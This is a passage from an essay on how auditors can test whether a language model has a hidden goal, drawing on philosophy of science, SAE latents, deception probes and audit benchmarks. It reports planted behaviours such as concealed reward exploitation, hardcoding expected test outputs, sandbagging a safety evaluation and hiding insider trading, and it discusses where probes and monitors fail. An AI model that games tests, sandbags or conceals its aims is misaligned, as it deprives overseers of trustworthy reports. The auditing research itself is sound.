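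The dispute is partly about what the direction will be used for. Someone who wants to control the network can use any direction that works, including one that activates a dormant pathway, but an auditor wants to know what the model does without intervention. The two sides didn't disagree much in the end, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version.

### Maps that can fit anything

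Researchers who patch along a direction assume that the network stores a variable along a straight line. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) investigated what happens without this assumption in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They studied causal abstraction, an approach in which a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. The researcher uses a reversible map to translate an activation into the algorithm's variables, replaces one variable's value with its value from another input, and translates the result back into an activation. The intervention succeeds if the network then gives the answer the algorithm would give.

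If the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task provably fits any network that solves the task, under fairly weak conditions. The main conditions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, at every layer, each possible output can be produced by some activation. Roughly, a powerful enough map can recover the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's output, and produce an activation that makes the network give that output. The map is then computing the algorithm itself, much as a probe can compute exclusive-or itself.

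Such maps can be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models for the task with the two names. The algorithm's only inner variable recorded the order of the names. In models with random weights, which can't do the task, the maps reached 100% success on examples outside their training data. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their success rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

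Restricting maps to linear functions restores the contrast between trained and random networks, but it requires assuming that networks store information linearly, which may be false for some variables. If researchers allow more complex maps, they have no principled place to stop. Researchers already faced this problem when choosing probes, and adding interventions doesn't remove it. They can still apply the same kind of map to a copy of the network with random weights. If the success rate is just as high there, the interventions are no evidence that the trained network uses the algorithm.

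The proof also shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on other kinds of input.

### Four checks

An auditor may use any method to find a "concealment" latent, since exploration is how researchers come up with hypotheses. Before reporting that the latent represents concealment, the auditor should run at least four checks.

| Check | What the auditor does | What a pass rules out |
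|---|---|---|
| Random network | Repeats the whole procedure on copies of the model with random weights | The text and the architecture produce the result without any training |
| Changed seed | Trains new SAEs with other seeds and looks for the same latent | The latent is an accident of one SAE's starting values |
| Rival explanation | Finds an input or intervention for which a named rival predicts something different | That rival, but not others |
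| New inputs | Writes down a prediction and tests it on a different kind of text | The label fits only the kind of text it came from |

For the third check, an obvious alternative explanation is that the latent responds to the topic of oversight. The auditor could ask the model to explain openly how audits work, and separately instruct it to keep a password from a user. The latent should activate only on the password task if it represents concealment, and only on the audit task if it responds to oversight. For the fourth check, testing on held-out examples of the same kind isn't enough, because the maps for random Pythia models passed that test.

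Most of these checks take little compute compared with training a language model, though training new SAEs for a large model can take a lot. The comparison with a random network is probably the easiest to pass, because a network with random weights can't answer questions about shutdown or anything else. A more demanding null model would be a trained model similar to the one under audit, but without the training that the auditor suspects produced the hidden goal. Suppose the latent fires in 30 out of 40 answers about oversight from the model under audit, and in 28 out of 40 from the other model. The latent has passed the comparison with a random network, but it hardly distinguishes a model that may have a hidden goal from one that doesn't.

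## When a theory-laden observation can test a theory

An auditor whose latent passes every check is still assuming, for instance, that keeping a password from a user is a fair example of concealment. A sceptic could object that if evidence always relies on theory, it can only confirm what the auditor already believed. Philosophers have debated the same objection to science as a whole.

### The circularity argument

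The argument has four premises:

1. Every observation depends on theoretical assumptions.
2. Those assumptions include the theory under test.
3. An observation that depends on a theory will agree with it.
4. An observation that would have agreed with a theory in any case doesn't test it.

If all four premises are true, no observation can test a theory. Duhem's work on instruments supports the premise that observations depend on theory. It also seems right that a result that was certain in advance tests nothing, since an auditor who would have reported a hidden goal whatever the latent did learns nothing from it. But the other two premises are not always true.

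Even if every observation depends on some theory, it need not depend on the theory under test. A doctor who uses a mercury thermometer to find out whether a drug lowers fever assumes that mercury expands when heated, but assumes nothing about the drug. *Can a Theory-Laden Observation Test the Theory* (Franklin, Anderson and colleagues, 1989) answers the circularity argument by holding that an observation can test a theory if the theory of the instrument is distinct from the theory under test. Peter Kosso's entry *Observation* (1998) in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar answer and adds that the history of science contains many observations that counted against the theories scientists were testing.

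Even when scientists do assume the theory under test, the result may go against it. Millikan designed his oil-drop experiment on the assumption that electric charge comes in equal units. If charge had been continuous, his drops could have carried 1.0, 1.3 and 1.7 units, and his apparatus would have shown it. (The drop he left out without explanation is a reminder that a researcher can still remove unwelcome results afterwards.)

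Michelson and Morley's experiment contradicted the theory they used to predict its result. They split a beam of light between two arms at right angles and calculated how far an interference pattern should shift as they turned the apparatus, assuming that light travels through a stationary medium, the aether. The expected shift did not appear. Some physicists tried to save the aether theory by proposing that an arm shrinks slightly in the direction of the earth's motion. Morley and Miller tested this proposal, but assumed in their calculations that the arms did not shrink. According to the philosopher Laymon, as cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this assumption was harmless because the predicted shift is practically the same with or without the shrinkage. Auditors can make the same check by running an analysis once with a doubtful assumption and once with its opposite.

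The circularity argument is a warning about particular cases. In *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, Doboszewski and Elder (2025) use the term inferential circularity for cases where scientists treat a measurement as evidence for a theory that was essential to producing the measurement. They consider reliance on theory harmful if it makes a contrary result impossible, or very unlikely even when the theory is false. They also see a potential problem when nobody has an independent way to check the method.

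### A thermometer that assumes the answer

The standard hard case, which Doboszewski and Elder take from Franklin, is an experiment that uses a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated. The thermometer itself works only if mercury expands when heated.

Suppose an experimenter tests whether mercury expands when heated by putting a mercury thermometer in a flask of mercury and heating the flask. If mercury expands, the level rises in both the flask and the thermometer. If mercury didn't expand, neither level would move, and the experimenter would conclude that the temperature had stayed the same. No reading could therefore count against the hypothesis. The problem is less severe for other substances. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 °C to 4 °C, and a mercury thermometer can show this because its reading rises while the water level falls.

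The experimenter can avoid this circularity by calibrating the mercury thermometer against a different kind. A constant-volume gas thermometer measures the pressure of gas in a rigid container, so it doesn't depend on anything expanding. If the mercury climbs whenever the pressure rises, the experimenter has a reason to trust the mercury thermometer without presupposing the hypothesis.

An alcohol thermometer would be a worse choice, since it also depends on a liquid expanding. It is also unclear which thermometer to believe. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides on Hasok Chang's book about the history of thermometry, compares thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three read 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point, but when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. Their agreement at 0 and 100 is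 no evidence of accuracy, because the makers put those marks there. Between the marks, converting a liquid's height into a temperature requires a law that connects the two, and testing that law seems to require already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

*A new role for data in the philosophy of science* proposes a solution to this kind of circularity. Data justify a claim only if the scientist's background theory is right, but this condition is no longer needed if people who start from different theories converge on the same view as they experiment. On this account, scientists don't need to start with a perfectly neutral instrument.

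An auditor can unknowingly build a hypothesis into the instrument used to test it. Suppose an auditor who is already convinced that a model has a hidden goal picks the latent that fires most on its answers about oversight and labels it "hidden goal". The latent will fire on those answers because the auditor chose it for doing so. The auditor could calibrate it by testing it on transcripts in which someone else has established, without using the latent, who is hiding what. A probe and a latent that an auditor has tuned on the same labelled examples will agree on those examples, much as thermometers containing different fluids agree at 0 and 100 °C because they were calibrated at those temperatures.

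### Degrees of independence

The thermometers show that independence comes in degrees. As a check on whether mercury expands, a second mercury thermometer has no independence, an alcohol one has a little, and a gas one has a lot. In a 1989 book on observability in physics, Kosso likewise resisted dividing the world into observable and unobservable things, and analysed observation by the information that reaches people through interactions with objects. Kosso's approach suggests assessing independence by tracing each step from the object to the report, listing the theory needed at each one, and checking how much of it overlaps with the theory under test.

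Hacking applied this kind of thinking to microscopes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, one of his two reasons for believing what a microscope shows is that biologists intervene. They inject fluid into a cell, expect the cell to change shape, and see it do so, which supports both the instrument and the observation. This helps explain why people kept trusting microscope images after Ernst Abbe showed that diffraction, which the earlier theory had left out, is important to how microscopes work.

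Hacking's other reason is that instruments built on different physics give the same result. Ordinary light microscopes, fluorescence microscopes and electron microscopes all show the same pattern of dots, called dense bodies, in a cell. Hacking argued that if the dots were artefacts, it would be a "preposterous coincidence" for such different physical processes to produce the same pattern.

The more detailed a pattern is, the less likely two methods are to match by chance. Five dots can be arranged in a field of 100 squares in about 75 million ways, so two unrelated artefacts would almost never match. An auditor usually asks whether a model has a goal, and two broken methods that answer at random will agree half the time. The auditor could get closer to Hacking's argument by comparing which of 40 answers each method flags. A close match would be very unlikely to come from separate accidents,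 but both methods could still be responding to the same irrelevant property, such as the length of the answer.

Biologists need a theory of light and electrons to call the microscopes different, but that theory does not depend on whether cells contain dense bodies. Relying on background theory is a more serious problem in interpretability, because researchers understand lenses much better than they understand how an SAE's training loss shapes its latents.

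### Fifteen years of agreement about mesosomes

Agreement between methods can also mislead a whole field. Electron microscopists found a bag-shaped membrane structure in certain bacteria and named it the mesosome. For 15 years they prepared specimens in various ways and took the images as evidence that mesosomes were real. They then concluded that the preparation was creating them. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued from this case that robustness, meaning agreement among several techniques, does not reliably distinguish real structures from artefacts.

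Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, used the same episode as a test case and defended robustness. Some techniques that seemed different shared an important step, the chemical treatment that microscopists usually used to preserve the bacteria. Those who froze bacteria very quickly, without chemical fixatives, did not see mesosomes. On this reading, agreement misled people because they counted variations on one procedure as independent evidence, and a more independent technique helped to correct them.

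Culp (1995), in *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry*, developed this into a general answer to circularity. Every technique depends on theory, but if several techniques depend on different theories and still agree, the result doesn't depend on any one of those theories. Culp argued that such agreement can remove dependence even on assumptions that a whole scientific community shares. Nederbragt (2003) similarly defined independent methods as ones that rely on different background knowledge, so two different machines don't necessarily count as independent methods.

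In *Mesosomes*, Hudson (1999) disputed Culp's account of the history and doubted that robustness matters much. Hudson argued that microbiologists rejected mesosomes through "reliable process reasoning", meaning that they worked out which procedures were reliable and believed the results of those procedures. For an auditor with limited time, Culp's account favors adding another method, while Hudson's favors checking the one already in use.

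SAEs trained with different random seeds are a close parallel in interpretability, since their agreement may come from the training loss they share.

### How much a second report adds

Some simple arithmetic shows how much shared assumptions matter. Suppose a method for detecting a hidden goal is sound with probability 0.6, meaning that its main assumption has a 60% chance of being true. If it is sound, it gives a positive report 90% of the time when the model has the goal and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it is unsound, it gives a positive report half the time regardless. The overall probabilities are

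P(positive | goal) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

P(positive | no goal) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26

Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, 2.85, which measures how strongly the report supports the goal. An auditor who began at 10%, or prior odds of 1 to 9, multiplies those odds by the ratio and gets 2.85 to 9, or 24%.

If a second method also gives a positive report, and it has its own assumption that is equally likely to be true, the two likelihood ratios multiply. Together they give 2.85 × 2.85, or 8.1, which raises the auditor's probability from 10% to 47%.

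Now suppose that the two methods share their assumption, and that they make the same mistake whenever it is false. The probabilities for two positive reports are

P(both positive | goal) = 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.686

P(both positive | no goal) = 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.206

The ratio is only 3.3, and the auditor ends up at 27% instead of 47%. Further reports make matters worse:

| Positive reports, all in agreement | Likelihood ratio with separate assumptions | Likelihood ratio with a shared assumption |
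|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 23 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 187 | 2.8 |
| 10 | about 35,000 | 2.0 |

When methods share an assumption, five unanimous reports are slightly weaker evidence than one, because sound methods make occasional mistakes of their own. Ten sound methods would all detect a real goal only 35% of the time, whereas unsound methods that err together always agree, so unanimity begins to suggest a shared artefact. For the auditor who started at 10%, the probability that the assumption is true falls from 60% to 35% after one positive report, 21% after two and 18% after three.

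A little disagreement can then strengthen the evidence. Under the same assumptions, two positive reports and one negative have a likelihood ratio of 9, nearly three times that of three positives. Unsound methods would never have disagreed, so the negative report shows that the methods are sound, and sound methods are right more often than not.

Real methods won't fit either case exactly. If two methods share an assumption but make separate mistakes when it fails, two positive reports give a ratio of 5.5, roughly midway between the other two results. The arithmetic still helps guard against counting the same evidence repeatedly. Someone who treated twenty SAEs as twenty independent methods would raise 2.85 to the twentieth power and get a ratio of more than a billion, whereas twenty positive reports with a fully shared assumption give a ratio of 1.4.

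### What interpretability methods have in common

An audit might combine latents, a probe, a natural language autoencoder and an intervention. These look like four methods, but they often share several things:

| Shared element | How methods come to share it | How it could make them agree wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | They read the same layer and tokens | All of them pick up the topic of the question, which dominates those tokens |
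| Prompts | The auditor applies every method to the same questions | Questions about oversight bring concealment to mind in any model |
| Linearity assumption | SAEs, linear probes and most steering work with directions | All of them misdescribe a curved representation in similar ways |
| Labelling model | One language model writes the labels, scores them and judges the transcripts | It counts tact or fiction as concealment every time |
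| List of suspected concepts | Researchers use one list to pick latents and train probes | Every method finds "concealment" because nobody listed "privacy" |

Sharing the activations does little harm, because the recordings are exact. The choice of layer and tokens matters more, but auditors can easily vary it, write new prompts, and have a different language model do the labelling. A natural language autoencoder can still have the labelling problem. Anthropic's started from one Claude model's guesses about what another was thinking, so if the model that made those guesses also labels the latents, its expectations may have shaped both the autoencoder and the labels.

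The list of suspected concepts is probably the hardest of these to change, since it reflects what the researchers think could be wrong. Another team with another SAE may well work from a similar list because they have read the same papers. One remedy is to have people who don't know what the auditors are looking for do some of the work, describing transcripts and latents in their own words.

Sometimes no independent method exists. Each black hole merger happens only once, and detectors record one signal from it. Physicists estimate the black holes' masses by comparing the signal with simulations based on general relativity, and they would like to use the same signal to test general relativity. Doboszewski and Elder regard this as the most severe of their cases. Physicists can detect a signal with a second search that doesn't use the simulated signals, and for a few events it has done better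 than the searches that do, but nobody has another way to estimate the masses.

Physicists can still run tests that the theory could fail. They check whether the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal imply the same masses. They subtract the best-fitting signal and check whether only noise remains. They also add numbers to the equations that would be zero if general relativity were right, and check whether values other than zero fit the data better.

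An auditor with only one SAE could adapt the subtraction test by using the SAE's reconstruction error, x − x̂, at each token. If a probe can predict concealment from that error alone, the SAE has missed relevant information, and an inactive "concealment" latent is not good evidence that concealment is absent.

### Conditions for independent evidence

The arithmetic and the historical cases suggest five conditions for a finding about a model's internals to count as independent evidence of a goal.

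1. The procedure could have produced a result against the hypothesis. In an early search for weak neutral currents, a kind of particle interaction, physicists first planned to record only events that produced a muon. Neutral currents don't produce one, so the experiment could not have found them, and the team changed the design in time. An audit that records only signs of concealment has a similar fault. If a positive report is equally likely with and without the goal, its likelihood ratio is 1.

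2. The hypothesis is not among the assumptions needed to read the instrument. If it is, as with the mercury thermometer, someone has calibrated the instrument in a way that doesn't use the hypothesis.

3. The method works equally well whether or not the hypothesis is true, or the auditor has allowed for the difference. Roush, in *Testability and Candor*, asks whether the theory under test is probabilistically relevant to the processes in the test procedure, and so to the reliability of the outcome. A hidden goal might be relevant in this way if a model that had one also represented it in an unusual form. Suppose the method is sound with probability 0.3 for models with the goal and 0.6 for models without it. The likelihood ratio of a positive report falls from 2.85 to 2.4. The loss is worse for a negative report. It would have lowered the auditor's 10% to 3.8%, and now lowers it only to 5.4%.

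4. The auditor counts every attempt. If an auditor tries five separate methods and mentions only that at least one was positive, the probability of being able to say so is 99.9% with the goal and 78% without it, a ratio of 1.3. Stopping early has a similar effect. Einstein and de Haas stopped looking for errors in their measurement of a magnetic property of the electron when the value matched their theory. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and settled on a value that didn't.

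5. When several methods agree, they don't share the assumption most likely to be false.

The first four conditions apply to a single finding. An auditor can meet them with one SAE and a good control, provided the auditor chose the latent, the threshold and the prompts before seeing the answers in question. The fifth concerns how much each further finding should add to the evidence. A pair of methods that fails it may still give useful evidence, as the ratio of 3.3 shows.

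### Can anyone certify that methods are independent?

A sceptic can accept all this and reply that independence is a matter of degree, that nobody knows how independent the methods are, and that the numbers above came from a made-up example in which everyone knew which assumptions the methods shared. People are least likely to write down the assumptions that everyone shares. The microscopists who believed in mesosomes also thought they had varied their techniques.

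The sociologist Harry Collins gave a more radical version of this reply, which he called the experimenters' regress. A correct result is one that comes from a working instrument, but scientists judge whether an instrument works by whether it gives correct results. His main example is Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, which six other experiments did not confirm. Each side could say that the other's detectors were faulty. Collins argued that scientists settle such disputes by negotiation, driven partly by careers and interests, rather than by any formal rule. He also thought calibration could not help, because a test signal is only a stand-in for the real one.

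The objection about stand-ins applies to audits too. A latent that correctly detects people hiding things in emails may not detect a model hiding its own aims. But calibration on stand-ins can still expose bad methods. If a latent fails even on the emails, auditors need a specific reason to think it would work on the harder case before they rely on it there. Success on many different stand-ins also leaves fewer differences that could make the latent fail on the real case.

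The objection about certification is harder to answer, but its effect can be estimated. Suppose an auditor is 90% sure that several methods have separate assumptions, but allows a 10% chance that they all share one and err together when it fails. Two positive reports then have a likelihood ratio of 6.9 instead of 8.1, a modest loss. The ratio rises to about 13.7 with four unanimous reports, then falls to 4.3 with ten. If each method detects a real goal 74% of the time, ten independent methods would all detect it only 5% of the time, so even a small chance of a shared fault becomes a serious explanation for their agreement.

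So the sceptic is right that adding methods can't produce certainty, and that a small doubt about their independence matters more with each one added. The circularity argument still fails, because a ratio of 6.9 is still evidence. But the sceptic's point makes Hudson's advice more attractive. Adding a second method that shares the first one's assumption raises the ratio from 2.85 to 3.3. Checking the assumption well enough to raise its probability from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the ratio to 6.1 with the first method alone. An auditor who has trained twenty SAEs would therefore do better to check whether the latent fires on tact and surprise parties before training another.

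## From findings about internals to claims about a model's goals

Suppose the auditor makes that check, and the "concealing intentions" latent stays inactive on tact and surprise parties. This is good evidence that the latent tracks concealment. But the auditor reported a hidden goal, and that conclusion needs five premises:

1. The latent is active while the model answers questions about oversight.
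2. Its label is right, so the latent represents concealment.
3. The model uses this representation to produce its answers.
4. The model uses it in a stable way across situations, to bring about some outcome, such as keeping overseers from learning something.
5. Having a goal consists in using a representation like this.

The whole argument is less likely to be right than any one of its steps. Suppose the label has an 80% chance of being right. If the label is right, there is a 60% chance that the model uses the representation, and if the model uses it, there is a 30% chance that the use is stable and serves an outcome. The chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 14%.

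### What each premise needs

Anyone with the weights, the prompts and the SAE can confirm that the latent is active. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the part of the system that carries information, from its content, which is what the information is about. The auditor has measured activity in the vehicle, and the label is a different kind of claim, about the content.

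Philosophers disagree about whether a representation gets its content from the inputs that activate it, the behaviour it produces, or something else. Suppose a latent fires whenever a text mentions something hidden, and makes the model's next sentence more cautious. A researcher would label it "concealment" based on its inputs but "caution" based on its effects. Both labels fit the latent, but only "concealment" would alarm an auditor.

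An intervention can test whether a model uses a representation of concealment, but a change in the answers isn't enough to show that the model is concealing something. The model may use the representation to understand the question, to predict what a spy in a story will do, or to recognise a dishonest answer and avoid it. In one Mythos Preview episode, amplifying a latent for risky code made the model refuse more often. If a model uses a concealment latent to conceal information, suppressing that latent should make its answers more forthcoming, and the auditor can write down this prediction before the intervention.

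Testing the premise about stable use requires observing the model in many situations. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right. Seeking the coin and running right look the same in any level where the coin is at the right-hand end, so distinguishing them requires moving the coin. Incidental behaviour can also look like a goal. When Arghal and colleagues left a useless key in the maze, GPT-OSS-20B still picked it up in 17% of runs.

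Williams and colleagues argue that the usual contrast between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour is misleading, because researchers typically start looking for a mechanism when some behaviour needs explaining. The imaginary auditor's model answered every question cooperatively, so the auditor has no behaviour that a hidden goal would explain.

No experiment can establish the last premise alone, since it concerns what the word "goal" means.

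### Reasoning backwards from a firing

An auditor might try to skip most of these steps by relying on the latent's track record. They would reason that the latent usually fires when the model deceives, and it fired here, so the model is probably deceiving. Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for the same kind of reasoning, from activity in a brain region to what a person was thinking.

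Suppose the latent fires in 90% of deceptive answers and 5% of others, and 1% of answers are deceptive. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are deceptive, and the latent fires in 90 of them. It also fires in 495 of the other 9,900. So of the 585 answers in which it fires, 90 are deceptive, or about 15%.

| Assumptions | Chance that a firing means deception |
|---|---|
| As above | 15% |
| The latent fires in all deceptive answers | 17% |
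| The latent fires in only 0.5% of other answers | 65% |
| 10% of answers are deceptive | 67% |
| The latent fires in 40% of other answers | 2% |

Cutting false alarms helps far more than catching every deceptive answer. The last row may be the most realistic for an audit. A latent that fires in 5% of honest answers overall could fire in 40% of honest answers about oversight, because the topic is associated with concealment. So the auditor needs the false-alarm rate for honest answers to the audit's own questions.

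In this example, the latent is more informative when it doesn't fire. Only 10 of the 9,415 answers in which it doesn't fire are deceptive, so the chance of deception falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But that depends on the latent firing in 90% of deceptive answers, and the "deception" latents in *The Secret Agenda* seldom fired when the model lied.

Probes can have much better error rates. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research set their probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers. The probe then caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers by Llama 3.3 70B, in tests that included concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. If 1% of answers are deceptive and the probe catches 95% of them, about 49% of the answers it flags will be deceptive.

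One of the probe's training sets contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisted of answers in simple role-playing scenarios. Training on either set assumes that deceiving on request or in a role looks the same inside the model as deceiving for its own ends. The insider-trading result is some evidence for this, because nobody had told the model to lie. But a model with a long-standing hidden goal might represent its own deception differently, so the probe would work worst when the auditor's hypothesis is true. The 1% false-positive rate comes from chat unrelated to deception, so honest answers about deception could trigger the probe more often.

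Even a correct detection of deception would not establish the model's goal, because a model can deceive someone once under pressure from a prompt, without having any lasting aim.

### The case against measuring goals

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from either behaviour or internals.

Their main behavioural target is a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which says that a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by assuming it is optimising for that goal. A mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese in a maze scores higher than one that wanders at random.

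Rajcic and Søgaard object that if the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so wandering at random is optimal too. MacDermott and colleagues' measure does give zero in such cases, because the mouse can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard also object that with a second mouse, each mouse's best move may depend on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

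Granularity is a more serious problem for an auditor. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and any of these goals would lead it to take the same steps through the maze. A model that gives evasive answers about oversight might likewise be avoiding shutdown, avoiding criticism, or producing the kind of answer its raters liked. Researchers can test particular pairs of these explanations against each other, for example by replacing the cheese with bread. Finer distinctions will always remain, but an auditor needs to test only those that affect how dangerous the model is.

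Looking inside the system raises two further problems. First, different systems, or even different parts of one system, can implement the same goal in different ways (multiple realisability). Second, a goal may depend partly on the environment. A mouse can search successfully for cheese while representing only "something yellow". A probe that found "yellow" would not show that the mouse's behaviour leads it to cheese. Researchers would also have to check what is yellow in the mouse's surroundings.

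### A test on a thousand networks

Rajcic and Søgaard supported the point about multiple realisability with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks that required separating two clouds of points. They then used linear and nonlinear classifiers to predict from each network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither type of classifier did better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

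The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the raw weights of separately trained networks differ for reasons unrelated to their tasks. For example, a network could multiply its input by a and then by b. Task A could be to output 6 times the input, and task B to output −6 times the input.

| Weights (a, b) | Output for an input of 1 | Task |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6 | A |
| (−2, −3) | 6 | A |
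| (2, −3) | −6 | B |
| (−2, 3) | −6 | B |

A linear probe given a and b can't tell the tasks apart, because the task depends on whether exactly one of the two is negative, which is exclusive-or again. But running each network once is enough to tell them apart.

Larger networks have many more equivalent versions. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour. Ten hidden neurons can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. Linear networks have even more equivalent versions, because one layer can rotate its output and the next can undo the rotation. With at most 1,000 examples, a classifier has little chance of learning to ignore these differences.

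If the two tasks need different boundaries, networks that perform them must differ in some way that the weights determine. The classifiers' failure shows that this difference is hard to extract from a raw list of weights. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the classifiers' own biases could explain the result, but they take the agreement between linear and nonlinear classifiers as a sign of something deeper. That agreement adds little evidence, because both kinds of classifier assume that a given position in the list plays a comparable role in every network, which is the assumption most likely to be false. A fairer test would give every network the same inputs and compare the activations or outputs.

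Separating clouds of points is also a task rather than a goal in the sense that applies to the mouse, because the networks don't act over time or face obstacles.

Multiple realisability still limits what auditors can infer. A probe that detects a goal in one model may fail on another model with the same goal, so researchers must retest it on each model. A model may also pursue a goal without having any unit for it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues on mice, whose brain cells tracked progress through a task rather than any particular goal. If a model worked this way, a search for a "goal" latent could find nothing, even if the model pursued the goal persistently.

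### Realists and interpretationists

Philosophers fall into roughly two camps on what a goal is. Realists hold that beliefs, desires and intentions are states inside an agent that cause its actions. Daniel Dennett held that people attribute goals by taking an "intentional stance" when a system is too complex to predict from its physics or its design. On his view, a goal is part of the best explanation of the system's behaviour and need not match a separate part of its machinery.

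The two views disagree about some possible models. Suppose a model has an internal state that resembles a wish to deceive its overseers, but the state would not affect its behaviour in any situation. A realist could say that the model has an idle goal, while Dennett would have no reason to attribute one. Suppose another model skilfully conceals its mistakes in every situation, but researchers find no single state responsible. Dennett would at once attribute the goal of deceiving its overseers. A realist would first want to know what causes the behaviour, but might accept a cause spread over thousands of units.

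Rajcic and Søgaard think Dennett's view rules out objective measurement, because several interpretations can all be valid if each predicts well in its own context. A measurement would then show only how well a system fits someone's framework. But that fit can itself be objective. If the hypothesis "it is heading for the exit" predicts 90 of an agent's next 100 moves and "it moves at random" predicts 25, anyone can check the count. Two interpretations may tie, and Dennett would then say there is no further fact to find, but that doesn't make all interpretations equally good. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with several agents.

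On Dennett's view, an internal finding is valuable to the extent that it improves predictions of behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluates interpretability tools in a similar way, by testing whether an AI agent with a tool predicts another model's behaviour better than an agent without it.

David Chalmers (2025) calls for propositional interpretability, which describes a system's attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the door is locked or wanting the overseers not to read the log. A latent called "concealment" specifies neither an attitude nor a proposition. The label names a topic but doesn't specify who conceals what, or whether the model wants this, fears it or expects it of somebody else. Arghal and colleagues place their maze study in this tradition, although the goal in that study came from the prompt.

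An auditor can often avoid choosing between these views by reporting a prediction, for example that the model will leave out more of its failures when it believes that nobody can check. A realist can treat a correct prediction as evidence of an inner cause, and a follower of Dennett can treat it as part of what having the goal consists of.

### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can test whether internal evidence leads to the right conclusion by planting a behaviour in a model and asking someone else to find it. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams who didn't know the objective found it. Four teams are too few to show what any one tool contributed, and the teams can't repeat the test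 once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and ran the agent 16 times on each version with each set of tools. The agent could always chat with the model. It ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

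With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model at all. It used a second AI model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. The effect of white-box tools, which read or change activations, depended on how the researchers had made the target:

| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
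|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Examples of good answers | +6.7 points |
| Chats demonstrating it | Examples of good answers | Less than 1 point |
| Documents describing it | Good and bad answers | −3.5 points |
| Chats demonstrating it | Good and bad answers | −3.8 points |

White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. In one version of a model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the agent found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 using SAE latents. But the agent found it in 15 runs with either of two tools that used only prompts and outputs, so the behaviour could be found without the SAE.

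Finding a relevant latent didn't always lead the agents to the right conclusion. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. An SAE turned up an active, reasonably labelled latent for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which is closely related to this behaviour. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed what the model was doing.

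Steering towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%. The researchers computed a direction from pairs of honest and dishonest answers and added it to the model's activations. The steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. The direction seems to have represented a tendency to confess as well as, or instead of, a tendency to tell the truth. Deception probes trained on similar pairs run the same risk.

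These audits meet some of the conditions for independent evidence well, because somebody other than the auditor knows the answer and the results include every run, even the failures. But the researchers told the agent to identify a planted behaviour, so "this model has no planted behaviour" was never a correct answer. The success rates measure how well an auditor can name a behaviour that is certainly there. They don't provide a false-alarm rate, which an auditor of a new model needs most.

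Shone and Dunlap had a better comparison for their neuron-based audits, because they could compare each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning. They applied this to models that had acquired hidden triggers or broadly bad behaviour through other training, looked for the neurons responsible, and built methods for finding the trained behaviour from the weights. The earlier model serves as a strict null model. An auditor who suspects that a goal emerged gradually over a long training run may have no clean earlier version to compare with.

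Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with natural language autoencoders did better than other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without seeing its training data. They also found evidence of something nobody had planted, though it was a belief rather than a goal. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model believed it was being tested when it hadn't said so. They checked these findings with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts.

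### Do planted goals resemble natural ones?

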